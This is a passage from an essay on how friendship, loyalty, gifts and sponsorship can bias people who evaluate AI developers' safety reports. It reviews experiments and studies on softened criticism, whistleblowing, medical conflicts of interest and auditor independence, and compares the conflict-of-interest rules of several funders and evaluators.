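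When participants disliked a painting that the artist cared about, 62% of the honest group said so outright, compared with 40% of the uninstructed group and 22% of the polite group. In the uninstructed group, the figure rose to 64% when the disliked painting meant nothing special to her. Outright lies were less common. In the uninstructed and polite groups, 16% claimed to like a painting she cared about, though they had earlier put it among the worst, compared with 3% of the honest group.

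Most of the softening involved no lies. Some participants avoided giving an overall opinion. They also tended to mention more good points and fewer bad ones when a painting was special to the artist, including good points they had not thought of when they wrote down their reasons. They remained fairly harsh about other people's paintings, which made the artist's own sound better by comparison. DePaulo and Bell think people in this position look for words they could defend as truthful if challenged.

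A safety report offers the same opportunities. The evaluator could praise the company's openness, list the missing second run among suggestions for future work, and write bluntly about a rival developer where she knows nobody. A fact-checker would find no errors. She might even consider herself honest, since DePaulo and Bell's participants who were given no instructions rated their own honesty about as highly as those told to be honest. Students who later watched the recordings could tell which paintings the participants had liked, but slightly overestimated how much they liked the special ones.

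The artist in this experiment was a stranger, so the experiment shows how people respond to someone who cares about the work, whether or not they are friends. Participants also met the artist face to face, with no time to prepare. An evaluator usually works through drafts and with colleagues, which should make it easier to catch a sentence that is too kind.

### Loyalty and whistleblowing

People can also stay silent because they think a good friend should. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five online studies of whistleblowing, defined as reporting someone's unethical behaviour to a third party. In the first, 83 people imagined witnessing seven offences, from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and rated how likely they would be to report the offender on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 for a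 stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close relative. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report overall.

To test whether these values affect the decision, the researchers asked 142 people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favour of fairness were more willing to report someone (an average of 5.0 against 4.5). The essays made the most difference when that person was a friend or relative, and almost none when it was a stranger. A repeat with 151 people found a smaller overall effect and weaker evidence that closeness mattered. In another study, people recalled an occasion when they could have reported someone they knew. Those who had reported the person gave fairness as the stronger motive, and those who had kept quiet gave loyalty, although people may choose the more flattering explanation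 afterwards.

Only the last study measured a decision that the participants thought was real. In it, 157 online workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty, then saw a careless piece of work, supposedly by the previous worker. They said whether that person had broken the rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. The fairness group was harsher, at 4.4 against 3.7, but they were judging a stranger. In a newspaper article about their findings, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

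Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analysed 2010 survey responses from 42,020 US federal employees. In the survey, 3,770 employees said that in the past year they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. About a third of them, 1,312 people, had not reported it, while 1,764 had told someone with the power to act. Another 601 had told only friends, family, colleagues or someone they did not specify. Since all 3,770 had noticed a problem, failure to see it cannot explain why some did not report it.

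Employees who worried about being disloyal to their organisation were less likely to have reported what they saw, and those concerned about fair treatment for people outside it were more likely to. The survey took place after they had decided whether to report, so some may have adjusted their stated values to fit what they had done, but Dungan and colleagues found the same association in a second, more controlled study.

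An evaluator should find it easier than a whistleblower to overcome loyalty to a friend, unless she and her friend have never talked about what her job might require. Everyone knows that an evaluator's job is to find faults, while a civil servant who reports a colleague does something the colleague did not expect and may see as betrayal. A weak safety test is also usually less serious than a crime.

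### Over-rapport

Ethnographers, who study people by spending long periods among them, have dealt with this problem for decades. The sociologist S. M. Miller described it in 1952 in *The Participant Observer and "Over-Rapport"*, an article about his research on the leaders of a local trade union. He had grown close to them, and they had trusted him with delicate information about how the union worked. He found he could not question their basic attitudes without causing serious conflicts, so he dropped some of his most searching questions. He could hardly become more distant, because the leaders would have noticed and stopped trusting him.

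Miller's account is only one man's experience, but it describes holding back before there is any finding to report, which the experiments miss. If an evaluator avoids asking her friend why he ran the test only once, she will have no awkward answer to leave out, and people who read her drafts won't see that she held back.

Over-rapport can also mislead the people being studied about what the researcher thinks of them. Rebecca Klatch, who interviewed women in American right-wing organisations in the 1980s, nodded to show that she understood them. Many took this as agreement and thanked her for presenting their views as someone who shared them. People who believe a researcher is on their side will be more hurt by what the researcher publishes. *The Problem with Rapport in Interview-Based Studies* (Rao, 2026) describes how one mother reacted to *Unequal Childhoods*, for which Annette Lareau had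 closely observed several families. After reading the book, the mother asked Lareau not to contact the family again, especially her son.

### What people in AI safety report

Some people in AI safety describe similar pressures, mostly in online posts and comments. People with a grievance have more reason to post than people who have never had trouble, and those whom the pressure has completely silenced don't post at all. These accounts are therefore good evidence that some people feel these pressures, but not of how many do.

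In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus reports that many people in the field have said they deliberately criticise the leading developers less in public, to stay on good terms with them. Brangus adds that some well-known friends have found that when they do not criticise someone, others assume they strongly approve. Brangus also writes that praise for one decision can look like support for the whole company, and that the company's staff sometimes cite it that way. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect a friendship may therefore give the company support she never intended.

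In an online discussion, another writer called criticism of AI companies a public good that too few people have an incentive to provide. The writer said that influential people in effective altruism had dismissed more critical groups as "not serious" or "untrustworthy". The writer thought some of those doubts were genuine, but that people had exaggerated them when the groups spoke out against the companies. If this is accurate, a critic risks her standing even with people who do not work at a developer.

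In a separate discussion about whether Anthropic's leaders could ever decide to stop, one commenter tried to imagine their position. The commenter guessed that the greatest obstacle, ahead of money and glory, would be the "extreme social conflict and awkwardness" of telling close friends to give up a project they had worked hard on.

Beth Barnes told TIME that when she left OpenAI, she felt she would be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. She described herself as very open and bad at hiding disagreement. Her account suggests that how hard it is to criticise friends depends on a person's temperament and position, and that some people find it harder to stay quiet.

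Others have found criticism easier than these accounts suggest. The creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers on safety, said that feedback from senior people in the field had been overwhelmingly positive, but acknowledged that those who disliked the site might not have said so. He agreed that people often avoid public criticism because they fear the consequences for themselves, their organisation or people close to them. The writer who had complained about the lack of criticism agreed that criticism had become less taboo over the previous year, but suspected that detailed ratings were more welcome than attacks on a company's whole strategy. The writer also suspected that the site did not seriously threaten the companies' interests.

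A researcher can also stay quiet because she sees little to criticise. When a student asked on an effective altruism forum why the community was so friendly to Anthropic, one person replied that many people there consider the company's approach reasonable. They may believe that AI systems will be easier to make safe than the student thinks, or that safety research needs access to the most advanced models. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume from a researcher's silence either that she is intimidated or that she supports the company.

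### The costs of breaking with friends

A researcher could escape much of this pressure by avoiding people who work at developers, but in such a close-knit field she might lose much of her social life. She might also come to depend on the developers' critics for friendship and approval, which could make disagreeing with them as hard as criticising a friend at a developer.

She may also grow hostile to people she no longer meets. The student on the forum asked why nobody was publicly shaming AI researchers every day. Shaming holds everyone at a company responsible for all its decisions, even staff who are arguing against them. Brangus, who is very critical of Anthropic and has friends there, advises people to see the company as a large organisation whose leaders disagree and whose parts respond to different incentives, rather than as a friend or an enemy. Brangus sometimes praises Anthropic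 for specific decisions, partly so that its employees will see the criticism as reasonable. AI Lab Watch's creator preferred to call such work "evaluation", because it should record what companies do well and because criticism is useful only if it is accurate.

A researcher who criticises friends at a developer may also lose information. Staff are less likely to explain a confusing result to someone who has denounced them, and she may then publish criticism that a short conversation would have corrected. But Rao warns interviewers not to assume that people become more honest as they get closer to a researcher. Relationships can sour, and some interviewers have learned a great deal as strangers or, in exceptional cases, by being confrontational. An evaluator who loses a friend at a developer may therefore lose less information than she fears.

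### What helps

The best-supported remedy is to tell people clearly to be honest and explain why. DePaulo and Bell did this with their honest group, who were much more likely to say they disliked the painting than participants without instructions. A manager could remind an evaluator before she writes that readers will rely on her real opinion. This is only a partial solution, because over a third of the honest group still did not voice their dislike. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society, which might appeal to people who would feel disloyal if they spoke up. Their essay experiments offer some indirect support for this, but they did not test that message.

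The evidence for rehearsing criticism with a colleague is weaker. Participants in Tesser, Rosen and Conlee's study spoke more freely to someone the news did not affect, so an evaluator may describe a fault more plainly to a colleague than to her friend. The colleague can then tell her if the plain description is missing from her draft. Rehearsal may also make the conversation with the friend less frightening, but that idea rests on experience and common sense. Rehearsal would work best with a colleague who does not know the friend.

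Experience also supports having friends outside the field. The writer who complained about the lack of criticism had found it much easier to assess AI companies after spending time with people in London and Washington, who had fewer ties to those companies. The writer admitted that someone who moved from those cities to the Bay Area might feel a similar change in the opposite direction. New friends may make it easier to question what old friends took for granted, whether or not those old friends were right. A researcher will also still have friends unconnected to AI if a report is badly received.

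Finally, a researcher can tell her friend early that her job may involve criticising his work. Miller's experience suggests doing this before the friendship becomes important to the research, because he found it hard to step back later. There is also some indirect evidence from a survey of more than 300 public utility employees, in which Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani found that people distorted what they told their superiors more when their own roles were unclear. An evaluator and her friend may both find criticism easier if they have already agreed that it is part of her role.

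She may still want to give him the bad news in person. Head and colleagues had 35 students play managers who had to deliver budget decisions. When the decision was a refusal, the students chose a face-to-face meeting more often than a phone call or memo. The researchers suggest that meeting in person lets people explain the decision and soften the bad news. But meeting in person also puts the evaluator in the position of DePaulo and Bell's participants, facing someone who cares about the work. If she settles the wording of her finding before they meet, she can be as kind as she likes in the conversation without weakening what her readers will see.

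## Deciding which relationships count and who should step aside

An evaluator may find it easier to criticise a friend once she has warned him that she might have to, but her organisation still has to decide whether she should review his work. That depends partly on whether a friendship counts as a conflict of interest, which medical researchers have argued about for years.

### The dispute in medicine

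*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) cites a survey in which 57% of core clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. Bero and Grundy think this is a mistake. They argue that substantial evidence shows that commercial sponsorship biases research at every stage, and that asking about researchers' beliefs, experience and intellectual commitments diverts attention from this bias.

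Their article opens with a Scottish court case from 2005 about a lifelong smoker. The judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, ruled in favour of Imperial Tobacco and considered the company's well-paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side. If strong conviction counts as a conflict of interest, a company can present the experts it pays as the neutral ones.

Bero and Grundy want institutions to manage interests in general through fair representation and accountability, which might mean appointing committee members who disagree with one another. They do not say that beliefs are harmless. In *Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest* (2018), they added that people were using the label "conflict of interest" as "ethical shorthand" for a variety of influences on research.

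Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017) took the opposite view in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*. They saw no meaningful conceptual distinction and few practical differences between financial and non-financial conflicts, and argued that both need careful attention because they are often entangled.

*Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a heart trial that shows how financial and non-financial interests can be entangled. Cardiologists who insert stents worked with heart surgeons to compare stents with bypass surgery. After five years the two treatments did equally well on a combined measure of deaths, strokes and heart attacks, but more of the patients with stents had died. A cardiologist might play down those deaths to protect an income or out of sincere faith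 in a procedure learned over a career, and a rule that covered only income would address only the first motive.

Most of this dispute is about beliefs, and friendship is an easier case. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (2025) gives the common example of a reviewer who knows the author's identity and is a close friend or staunch rival. Its more controversial example is an author who helps lead an advocacy organisation. *Conflict of interest in peer-reviewed medical journals*, from the World Association of Medical Editors, also covers the tendency to judge the work of friends or foes differently because of the relationship.

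Stepping aside helps when someone else could do the job without the same interest. It suits friendships, because an organisation can usually find someone who isn't friends with the person who wrote a safety report. But everyone has beliefs about how dangerous AI is, and replacing a worried evaluator with an unworried one only exchanges one belief for another. Bero and Grundy's remedy of mixing people with different outlooks suits beliefs better. Marc Rodwin's legal approach, described in *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, can also apply to friendship, because it covers "conflicting loyalties" as well as financial incentives.

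Bero and Grundy's point about evidence is somewhat persuasive here too. *Understanding “interests”*, a 2025 paper on the history of the subject, acknowledges that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts less than financial ones, though it describes the evidence as growing. The studies of auditors and peer reviewers already give some reason for concern about friendship in particular.

Their warning about diverted attention deserves to be taken more seriously in AI safety. A consulting firm such as Accenture, with commercial ties to a developer, could look neutral beside a nonprofit whose staff have friends at that developer, just as the tobacco company's experts looked neutral to the judge. An organisation can avoid this by recording both commercial ties and friendships. The warning is a poor reason to ignore friendships with the people under review, and Wiersma and colleagues have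 the better argument about those.

### What existing rules cover

The medical editors deliberately set no universal standard for when a conflict is serious enough to matter, so each organisation has to set its own. One of the most detailed attempts comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism, including for AI safety. Oliver Habryka, then a member of the fund's committee, posted a first draft of its rules in *Request for Feedback* and defended it at length in the comments. The fund expected to give much of its money to people its members already knew, so the draft relied heavily on disclosure and made recusal rare.

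Under the draft, a member has grounds for recusal if the applicant is a close relative, a current romantic or sexual partner, or a former partner from a relationship that ended less than a year ago. A member who lives with the applicant, or whose "substantial" relationship with them ended earlier than that, can still vote, but the fund would make the tie public if it awarded the grant. "Substantial" might mean more than three dates or longer than two weeks.

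Close friends must disclose their relationship, but ordinary friends need not. The draft suggests treating a member and an applicant as close friends if they have spent about four hours a month together over the past year, alone or in a small group, or if they have worked together on a significant project. A project is significant if it had at least $10,000 at stake or took more than 50 hours of work.

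The public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* gives no such thresholds. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relevant relationships, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored, and update it at least once a year. The legal team recommends how to handle each conflict. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, because a board member owes loyalty to the grantee. Staff can often attend board meetings as observers instead.

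The US National Science Foundation's conflict rules focus on shared work. A scientist who reviews grant applications for the foundation has a conflict if she collaborated or published with the applicant in the past 48 months, or edited a journal or conference proceedings with them in the past 24 months. If one of them supervised the other's doctorate, the conflict is permanent. The foundation's form for reviewers also mentions close personal friendship, but the reviewer decides whether a friendship might affect her judgement or appear to a reasonable person to affect it.

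The disclosure rules in Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* cover only romantic and financial relationships. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may still write about the wider industry or the company's competitors, as long as the article discloses the marriage. Disclosure matters here because a reporter can help one company by covering its rivals harshly.

The table compares how these rules treat someone who has a partner or a close friend working at the organisation under review.

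| Rules | Partner works there | Close friend works there |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund draft | Member may vote; the fund publishes the tie if it makes the grant | The same, if the friend is very close |
| Coefficient Giving | Investigator lists the tie; the legal team recommends what to do | The same |
| National Science Foundation | Reviewer must treat a spouse's job there as if it were her own | Reviewer decides whether the friendship matters |
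| Transformer | Reporter may not cover the company directly | No disclosure |

A fund member whose husband works for an applicant could therefore vote on the grant, while a Transformer reporter in the same position could not write about the company. The rules probably differ mainly because Transformer can find a substitute more easily than the fund can. An editor can usually give a story to another reporter, but Habryka said that often only one or two fund members knew enough to assess an application.

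Rules that cover only a partner's current job miss later appointments, such as Paul Christiano's to the board of OpenAI's foundation. Under Coefficient Giving's broader policy, staff should generally disclose a potential conflict as soon as they can reasonably foresee it concretely arising.

Evaluators have published less about friendship. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, but its published norms do not mention friends or partners. METR says it will mitigate conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclose any that remain. It covers particular relationships in a longer policy rather than in its public summary. METR still puts mitigation before disclosure, whereas under the fund's draft members would normally disclose a tie and carry on.

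The evaluator reviewing her former flatmate's safety report would face different rules at almost every organization. At Coefficient Giving, she would list him as a close friend and wait for the lawyers to respond. At Transformer, she could proceed without telling readers about the friendship. Under the fund's draft, having shared a flat in the past would not count, so the outcome would depend on how often they still see each other.

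### Measuring a friendship

Suppose she and her former flatmate have an hour-long dinner every week. That makes 52 hours a year, or about 4.3 a month, which is above the fund's line of roughly four. If they miss five dinners because of holidays and illness, the total falls to 47 hours, or 3.9 a month, just below the line, but missing those dinners would not make her impartial. Habryka wrote "something like" before the figure, so he evidently did not intend it to be that exact.

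A larger weakness is that hours of contact are a poor measure of affection. She might see another friend only twice a year but owe him a great deal because he looked after her during a breakdown. Living arrangements are no better a guide. Habryka had lived in houses with more than 18 people and barely knew some of them, and he considered applying the housemate rule only to homes with up to about seven residents.

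The project threshold would cover far more people. Fifty hours is little more than a full working week, so most pairs of researchers who have written a paper together would cross it. The draft also counts past projects without a time limit, whereas the National Science Foundation stops counting collaborations after four years. Neither rule would cover a co-author's co-author, although Teplitskiy and colleagues found that such reviewers were also more generous than strangers.

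The draft partly makes up for these gaps with a list of non-binding considerations. Members should be more willing to disclose a tie if they have received a major favour from the applicant, including emotional support at a difficult time, or have shared an intense experience such as a week-long silent retreat. The same applies if there is a history of quarrels, even on social media, or a large imbalance of power, for instance if the applicant is in serious financial trouble. More generally, members should consider whether they would find it unusually hard, emotionally, to turn the applicant down.

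An evaluator can similarly ask herself whether she would find it unusually hard to publish a harsh finding about this person's work. Her answer covers much of what a count of hours misses. But she is judging herself, and the experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that people underestimate how much loyalty biases them. A crude number is useful because it can prompt a conversation even when she feels sure she is impartial.

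Some commenters on the draft disliked how detailed it was. One pointed out that if friendship is defined precisely, a member who doesn't disclose a friendship appears to be saying it isn't important. Others thought that references to drug use and "metamours" (a partner's other partners) would put off donors. One of them added that a fund that named such things would look more entangled than funds with the same ties that called them "important social relationships".

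Habryka replied that vague rules had failed in practice. He wrote that more than half of the clearest cases he had seen of conflicts leading to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' general policies had basically not addressed them. Most of those cases were confidential, so readers could not check them. He accepted that splitting the document into a short formal policy and a separate set of examples would be reasonable. Evaluators could do the same, since staff need to know whether a weekly dinner counts but the public has little use for the detailed calculations.

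### From a list of ties to a remedy

An organisation needs to know about ties before it assigns the work, whatever thresholds it chooses. Coefficient Giving's lists serve this purpose reasonably well. A manager planning an evaluation could compare each person's list with the names of the people who wrote the developer's safety report, ran its tests or supervised the project. At the start of each grant investigation, Coefficient Giving also makes the investigator responsible for making sure her manager and the other approvers know about any conflict.

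A yearly update is too slow on its own, because a relationship that begins in February could affect several evaluations before the next January. Coefficient Giving encourages staff to add new ties as they arise. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, gives managers 48 hours to disclose a new romantic relationship with someone in their reporting line. Evaluators could reasonably adopt such a deadline for disclosing new partners who work at a developer, but it would be hard to apply to friendships, which rarely have a starting date.

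People will leave names off their lists if they expect to be penalized for including them. Coefficient Giving tells staff that it will never hold excessive disclosure against them, but that it may treat failure to disclose as a performance issue. Staff who are unsure whether a friendship is close enough to count therefore have a reason to disclose it.

The next step is to grade each tie by how serious a conflict it creates. Thompson's measures of severity help, especially the closeness of the relationship and the amount of discretion the work allows. By both measures, the evaluator's conflict over her former flatmate's report is fairly serious. It would be milder if he worked in an unrelated part of the company.

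She should not do the grading alone. One commenter on the fund's draft recommended the Australian Public Service's system, in which officials report any real or perceived conflict to a senior manager. The manager decides how to handle it and keeps a non-public record, available if someone later raises a concern. The commenter thought this could pass the "pub test" (whether the customers of an average pub would find the arrangement legitimate) without exposing people's private lives.

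Habryka was wary of a related proposal for an external board. He worried that its members would have even less time than the fund's, and that in organisations with many boards, nobody is really responsible. Another commenter replied that a board meant to prevent huge errors could be useful even with very little time. A small evaluator may not need a board, since a manager with no ties to the developer could decide most cases in a short email exchange.

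Once someone has judged how close a relationship is, the mildest remedy is to disclose it to the colleagues who will approve the evaluator's work. This may be enough when the two people are only old acquaintances. The colleagues can then read her draft more sceptically, but they will see only the evidence she chose to include.

Adding an independent reviewer deals with that problem if the reviewer examines the evidence before seeing the evaluator's conclusions. The reviewer might well ask why the developer ran its central test only once. This takes more time, but the organisation keeps the evaluator's knowledge and learns from any disagreement between the two.

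Habryka also considered giving less weight to the vote of a member with a conflict. Suppose three evaluators score a safety argument from 1 to 5, and the author's friend gives it a 4 while the other two give it a 2. The plain average is about 2.7. If the friend's score counts half as much as each of the others, the average falls to 2.4, and without her score it is 2. The adjustment works only if the other two reached their scores independently. If they relied on her explanation of the evidence, reducing her weight will not remove her influence on their scores.

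According to Habryka, the fund already had a less formal practice. When the only strong supporters of a grant had a possible weak conflict, members sought more references and other outside evidence, but usually still took those supporters' votes into account. An evaluation team could similarly require a further check whenever the only person who finds a safety argument adequate is a friend of its author.

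### Whether recusal wastes the best-informed judgement

Recusal is the strongest of these remedies, and it caused the most disagreement. The first commenter called the fund's draft too lax and thought a close friendship or active collaboration should obviously require a member to step aside. Habryka considered recusal "a pretty bad tool" for this purpose.

His main reason was that the member who knew a project best also tended to be friends with the people behind it. No member worked on the fund full-time, and the group could not realistically spend more than an hour together on each grant. If the one member who understood a project stepped aside, the others could rarely learn enough to make up for it, and the fund was much less likely to make the grant. He also thought frequent recusals would discourage grantmakers and the people behind promising projects from getting to know each other.

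He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. As he understood it, many Open Philanthropy staff had been involved in the work that grew into the centre, which would not have been feasible without them, and they also knew the most about the grants it later received. He did not know Open Philanthropy's internal rules, so the example shows why a funder might avoid recusal, but not that Open Philanthropy did.

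Several commenters answered that a recused member could still tell the others what she knew and even recommend a decision. The others would then have to investigate for themselves, which Habryka said he wanted. Recusal would also make life less awkward for grantmakers, because their friends would worry less about being judged by them. It also protects privacy, since the fund did not generally publish recusals. One commenter suggested letting applicants ask for a particular member's recusal if they did not want the fund to publish a past relationship.

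Habryka thought this arrangement could make accountability worse. If the other members had no time to investigate, they would have to take the recused member's word. Their votes would then reflect how much they trusted her, but the record would show an independent decision.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that a policy achieves nothing if members with large conflicts still make the decision in practice. On that view, other members should research the application themselves. By comparison, a US Supreme Court justice who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote.

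They disagreed partly because people use "recusal" to mean two different things. Full recusal means having no role in the work, while partial recusal means giving information but not helping to reach the conclusion. Partial recusal suits evaluators if colleagues treat the recused person as they would any other witness. They can ask her how the company's training system works, write down her answers and check them against documents, but they should not ask her whether the former flatmate's argument is good enough.

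The main obstacle at the fund was a lack of time, and evaluators often have more. Colleagues who spend weeks on a safety report can learn much of what a recused specialist knows, which is unlikely in an hour's discussion of a grant. A short investigation falls in between. The three researchers who visited OpenAI had six days there, so replacing one of them with someone less expert could have weakened their work considerably.

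Funders and evaluators also have different aims. Habryka's argument relied on "hits-based giving", the idea that a funder should accept many failures in exchange for a few enormous successes. Such a funder benefits from people who argue passionately for unusual projects, and those people often know the applicants. An evaluator is looking for faults, so it loses less by excluding an author's enthusiastic friend, though excluding the only person who would recognise a subtle flaw is still a serious loss.

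One defender of the draft argued that friends can judge each other. Chief executives, the defender said, often work closely with 5 to 20 people for years and may even have lived with some of them, yet many still make sensible decisions about whom to move or dismiss. The comparison is a fair warning against treating bias as inevitable. But a chief executive who keeps an incompetent friend usually sees and suffers the consequences, whereas an evaluator who accepts a weak argument may never learn that it was weak. Hwang and Kim's findings on company boards also count against the comparison.

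There is a strong case for partial recusal when an evaluator would be judging the work of a partner, a close relative or a very close friend. Colleagues can still draw on what she knows, and readers don't have to wonder whether affection decided a borderline question. For weaker ties, an independent reviewer usually provides most of the same benefit with less disruption.

### When too few people are free

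Recusal is practical only if enough qualified people remain. One commenter on the fund's draft wanted at least two people to make every decision, and did not want applicants to lose their chance of a grant because they knew several members. Suppose an evaluator has five people qualified to review a certain developer, each with a 60% chance of having a close tie to it. If the ties are independent, the chance that all five have one is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance that exactly one person has no close tie is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 26%. The evaluator would therefore have fewer than two unconflicted reviewers about a third of the time.

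In reality the ties are not independent, because colleagues share friends, offices and former employers. If one of the five is close to a company's safety team, the others have probably met the team too. In the extreme case, either all five have a tie or none do. Each person's chance of having a tie is still 60%, but the chance that at least two have none drops to 40%.

In a less extreme and more realistic case, the organisation reviews two developers equally often. One is nearby and draws on the same social circle, so each reviewer has a 90% chance of a close tie to it. For the other, more distant developer, the chance is 30%. The average is still 60%. At least two reviewers will be free about 97% of the time for the distant developer, but only about 8% of the time for the nearby one. The overall figure of about 53% obscures how badly placed the organisation is to review the company it knows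 best.

Hiring more people from the same circle helps little. With eight reviewers instead of five, the chance of finding two who are free to review the nearby developer rises only from 8% to 19%. Choosing people with different connections works much better. If three of the original five always have ties and the other two never do, 60% have ties on average, as before, but two people are always free.

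One commenter on the draft similarly recommended that the fund appoint more people who were romantically, socially or geographically isolated from the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only member who lived there, but he still expected that if friendship required recusal, the fund would very often have only one member able to vote. Living outside the Bay Area evidently does not remove someone from a network whose members also meet online and at conferences.

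When Coefficient Giving chooses a remedy for a conflict of interest, it considers whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available, and METR makes a similar trade-off. This is sensible in any single case, but the rules are likely to be most lenient where close ties are most common, because few alternatives exist there. An evaluator that records how often it assigns someone despite a close tie, and to which developer, can see where it most needs to recruit or borrow an outside reviewer. An academic or government specialist may need several weeks to learn what the evaluator's own staff already know, so it is best to find one before the developer's next model is ready for review.

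## Payments, gifts, shares and job prospects

An outside reviewer with no friends at a developer may still take its money, own its shares or hope to work there. These interests can also overlap with friendship. If a reviewer's former flatmate works for a developer and takes her to dinner, and the company pays, the dinner is both a social occasion and a gift from the company.

### How small gifts influence people

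Suppose a safety researcher spends a week at a developer's office and eats a free lunch there every day. She would find it absurd that the lunches could change her opinion of a safety test. Many doctors have felt the same about lunches from drug companies, and medical researchers have studied whether they were right.

In *A Social Science Perspective on Gifts to Physicians From Industry*, Jason Dana and George Loewenstein (2003) thought that gifts, like the pressures behind moral seduction, bias people without their noticing. They argued that policies on gifts mistakenly treated them as bribes, which a doctor would knowingly weigh against the patient's interests, so that a pen would be too cheap to matter. They therefore doubted that limiting the size of gifts or teaching doctors about bias would do much good, and they favoured banning gifts altogether.

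A gift also leaves the recipient feeling indebted. *All Gifts Large and Small* (Katz, Caplan and Merz, 2003) cites considerable social science evidence that gifts of negligible value can influence people without their always realising it. Refusing a kind gesture is awkward, so people often end up indebted to someone they would not have chosen. Prescrire, a French journal that reviews medicines, considers this reason enough for doctors to refuse industry gifts.

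The giver usually decides how the recipient can return the favour. A doctor who accepts a pen from a drug company's sales representative cannot simply give one back. Healthy Skepticism, a group that criticises drug marketing, notes that the only favour the representative wants in return is support for the company's products. The evaluator is in much the same position, since the developer most wants a favourable report from her. In both cases, other people bear the consequences. Slate's *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?* (2017) points out that patients and insurers pay for the needlessly expensive drug. The public would bear the risk from an unsafe AI system.

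Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) looked for this influence in American prescribing records. They compared drug companies' payments to doctors in the last five months of 2013 with prescriptions to Medicare patients that year. The data covered 279,669 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal linked to one of the drugs had higher odds of prescribing it over its alternatives, by 18% for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% for two blood pressure drugs, and more than 100% for an antidepressant. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs more.

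These figures show an association, and the meals may have caused only part of it. Sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like their product, and those doctors may be more willing to accept meals. Some of the prescriptions must have come before the meals, since the prescribing data covered the whole year. Even if the visits changed what doctors prescribed, the sales talk over lunch may have mattered more than the food.

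A 2017 study by Ian Larkin, Loewenstein and colleagues provides better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of doctors who accepted lunch with doctors who did not. As described in Slate, the study compared doctors at 19 academic medical centres that restricted visits from sales representatives between 2006 and 2012 with similar doctors elsewhere. Promoted drugs had about 19% of the market among the centres' doctors before the restrictions, and that share fell by 1.67 percentage points, or nearly a tenth, relative to the comparison group. However, the centres chose for themselves whether to act, so other changes could have contributed, and the restrictions covered sales visits as well as gifts.

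Doctors are poor judges of how much contact with industry influences them. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman et al., 2001) surveyed 105 trainee doctors in one American hospital programme. It found that 61% said industry contact did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were equally unaffected. Some of the trainees may have been right about themselves, but the group as a whole cannot have been. An evaluator who is sure that free lunches do not affect her should expect her colleagues to be just as sure about themselves, and should consider whether she believes them.

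### Who pays for the research

A research sponsor has more influence than someone who buys lunch, because it can help decide what to study. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would.

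Careless methods did not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less well with their own results. A sponsor can also skew the evidence, even when its trials are well run, by testing its drug against a weak competitor or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. Lundh and colleagues compared existing studies, so they could not determine how much each explanation contributed.

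Checking an evaluator's calculations therefore can't rule out a sponsor's influence. An evaluator could run every test correctly and still give a misleading picture if the developer chose easy tests. A developer can influence what an evaluator examines without paying anyone. Wijk and colleagues took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI decided which dates their investigation would cover.

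### The experiment in Gujarat

Researchers can rarely assign funding at random, so the most useful evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from an experiment with factories. In Gujarat, India, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an alternative they tested with the regulator.

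The experiment ran for two years and included 473 plants. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

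Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

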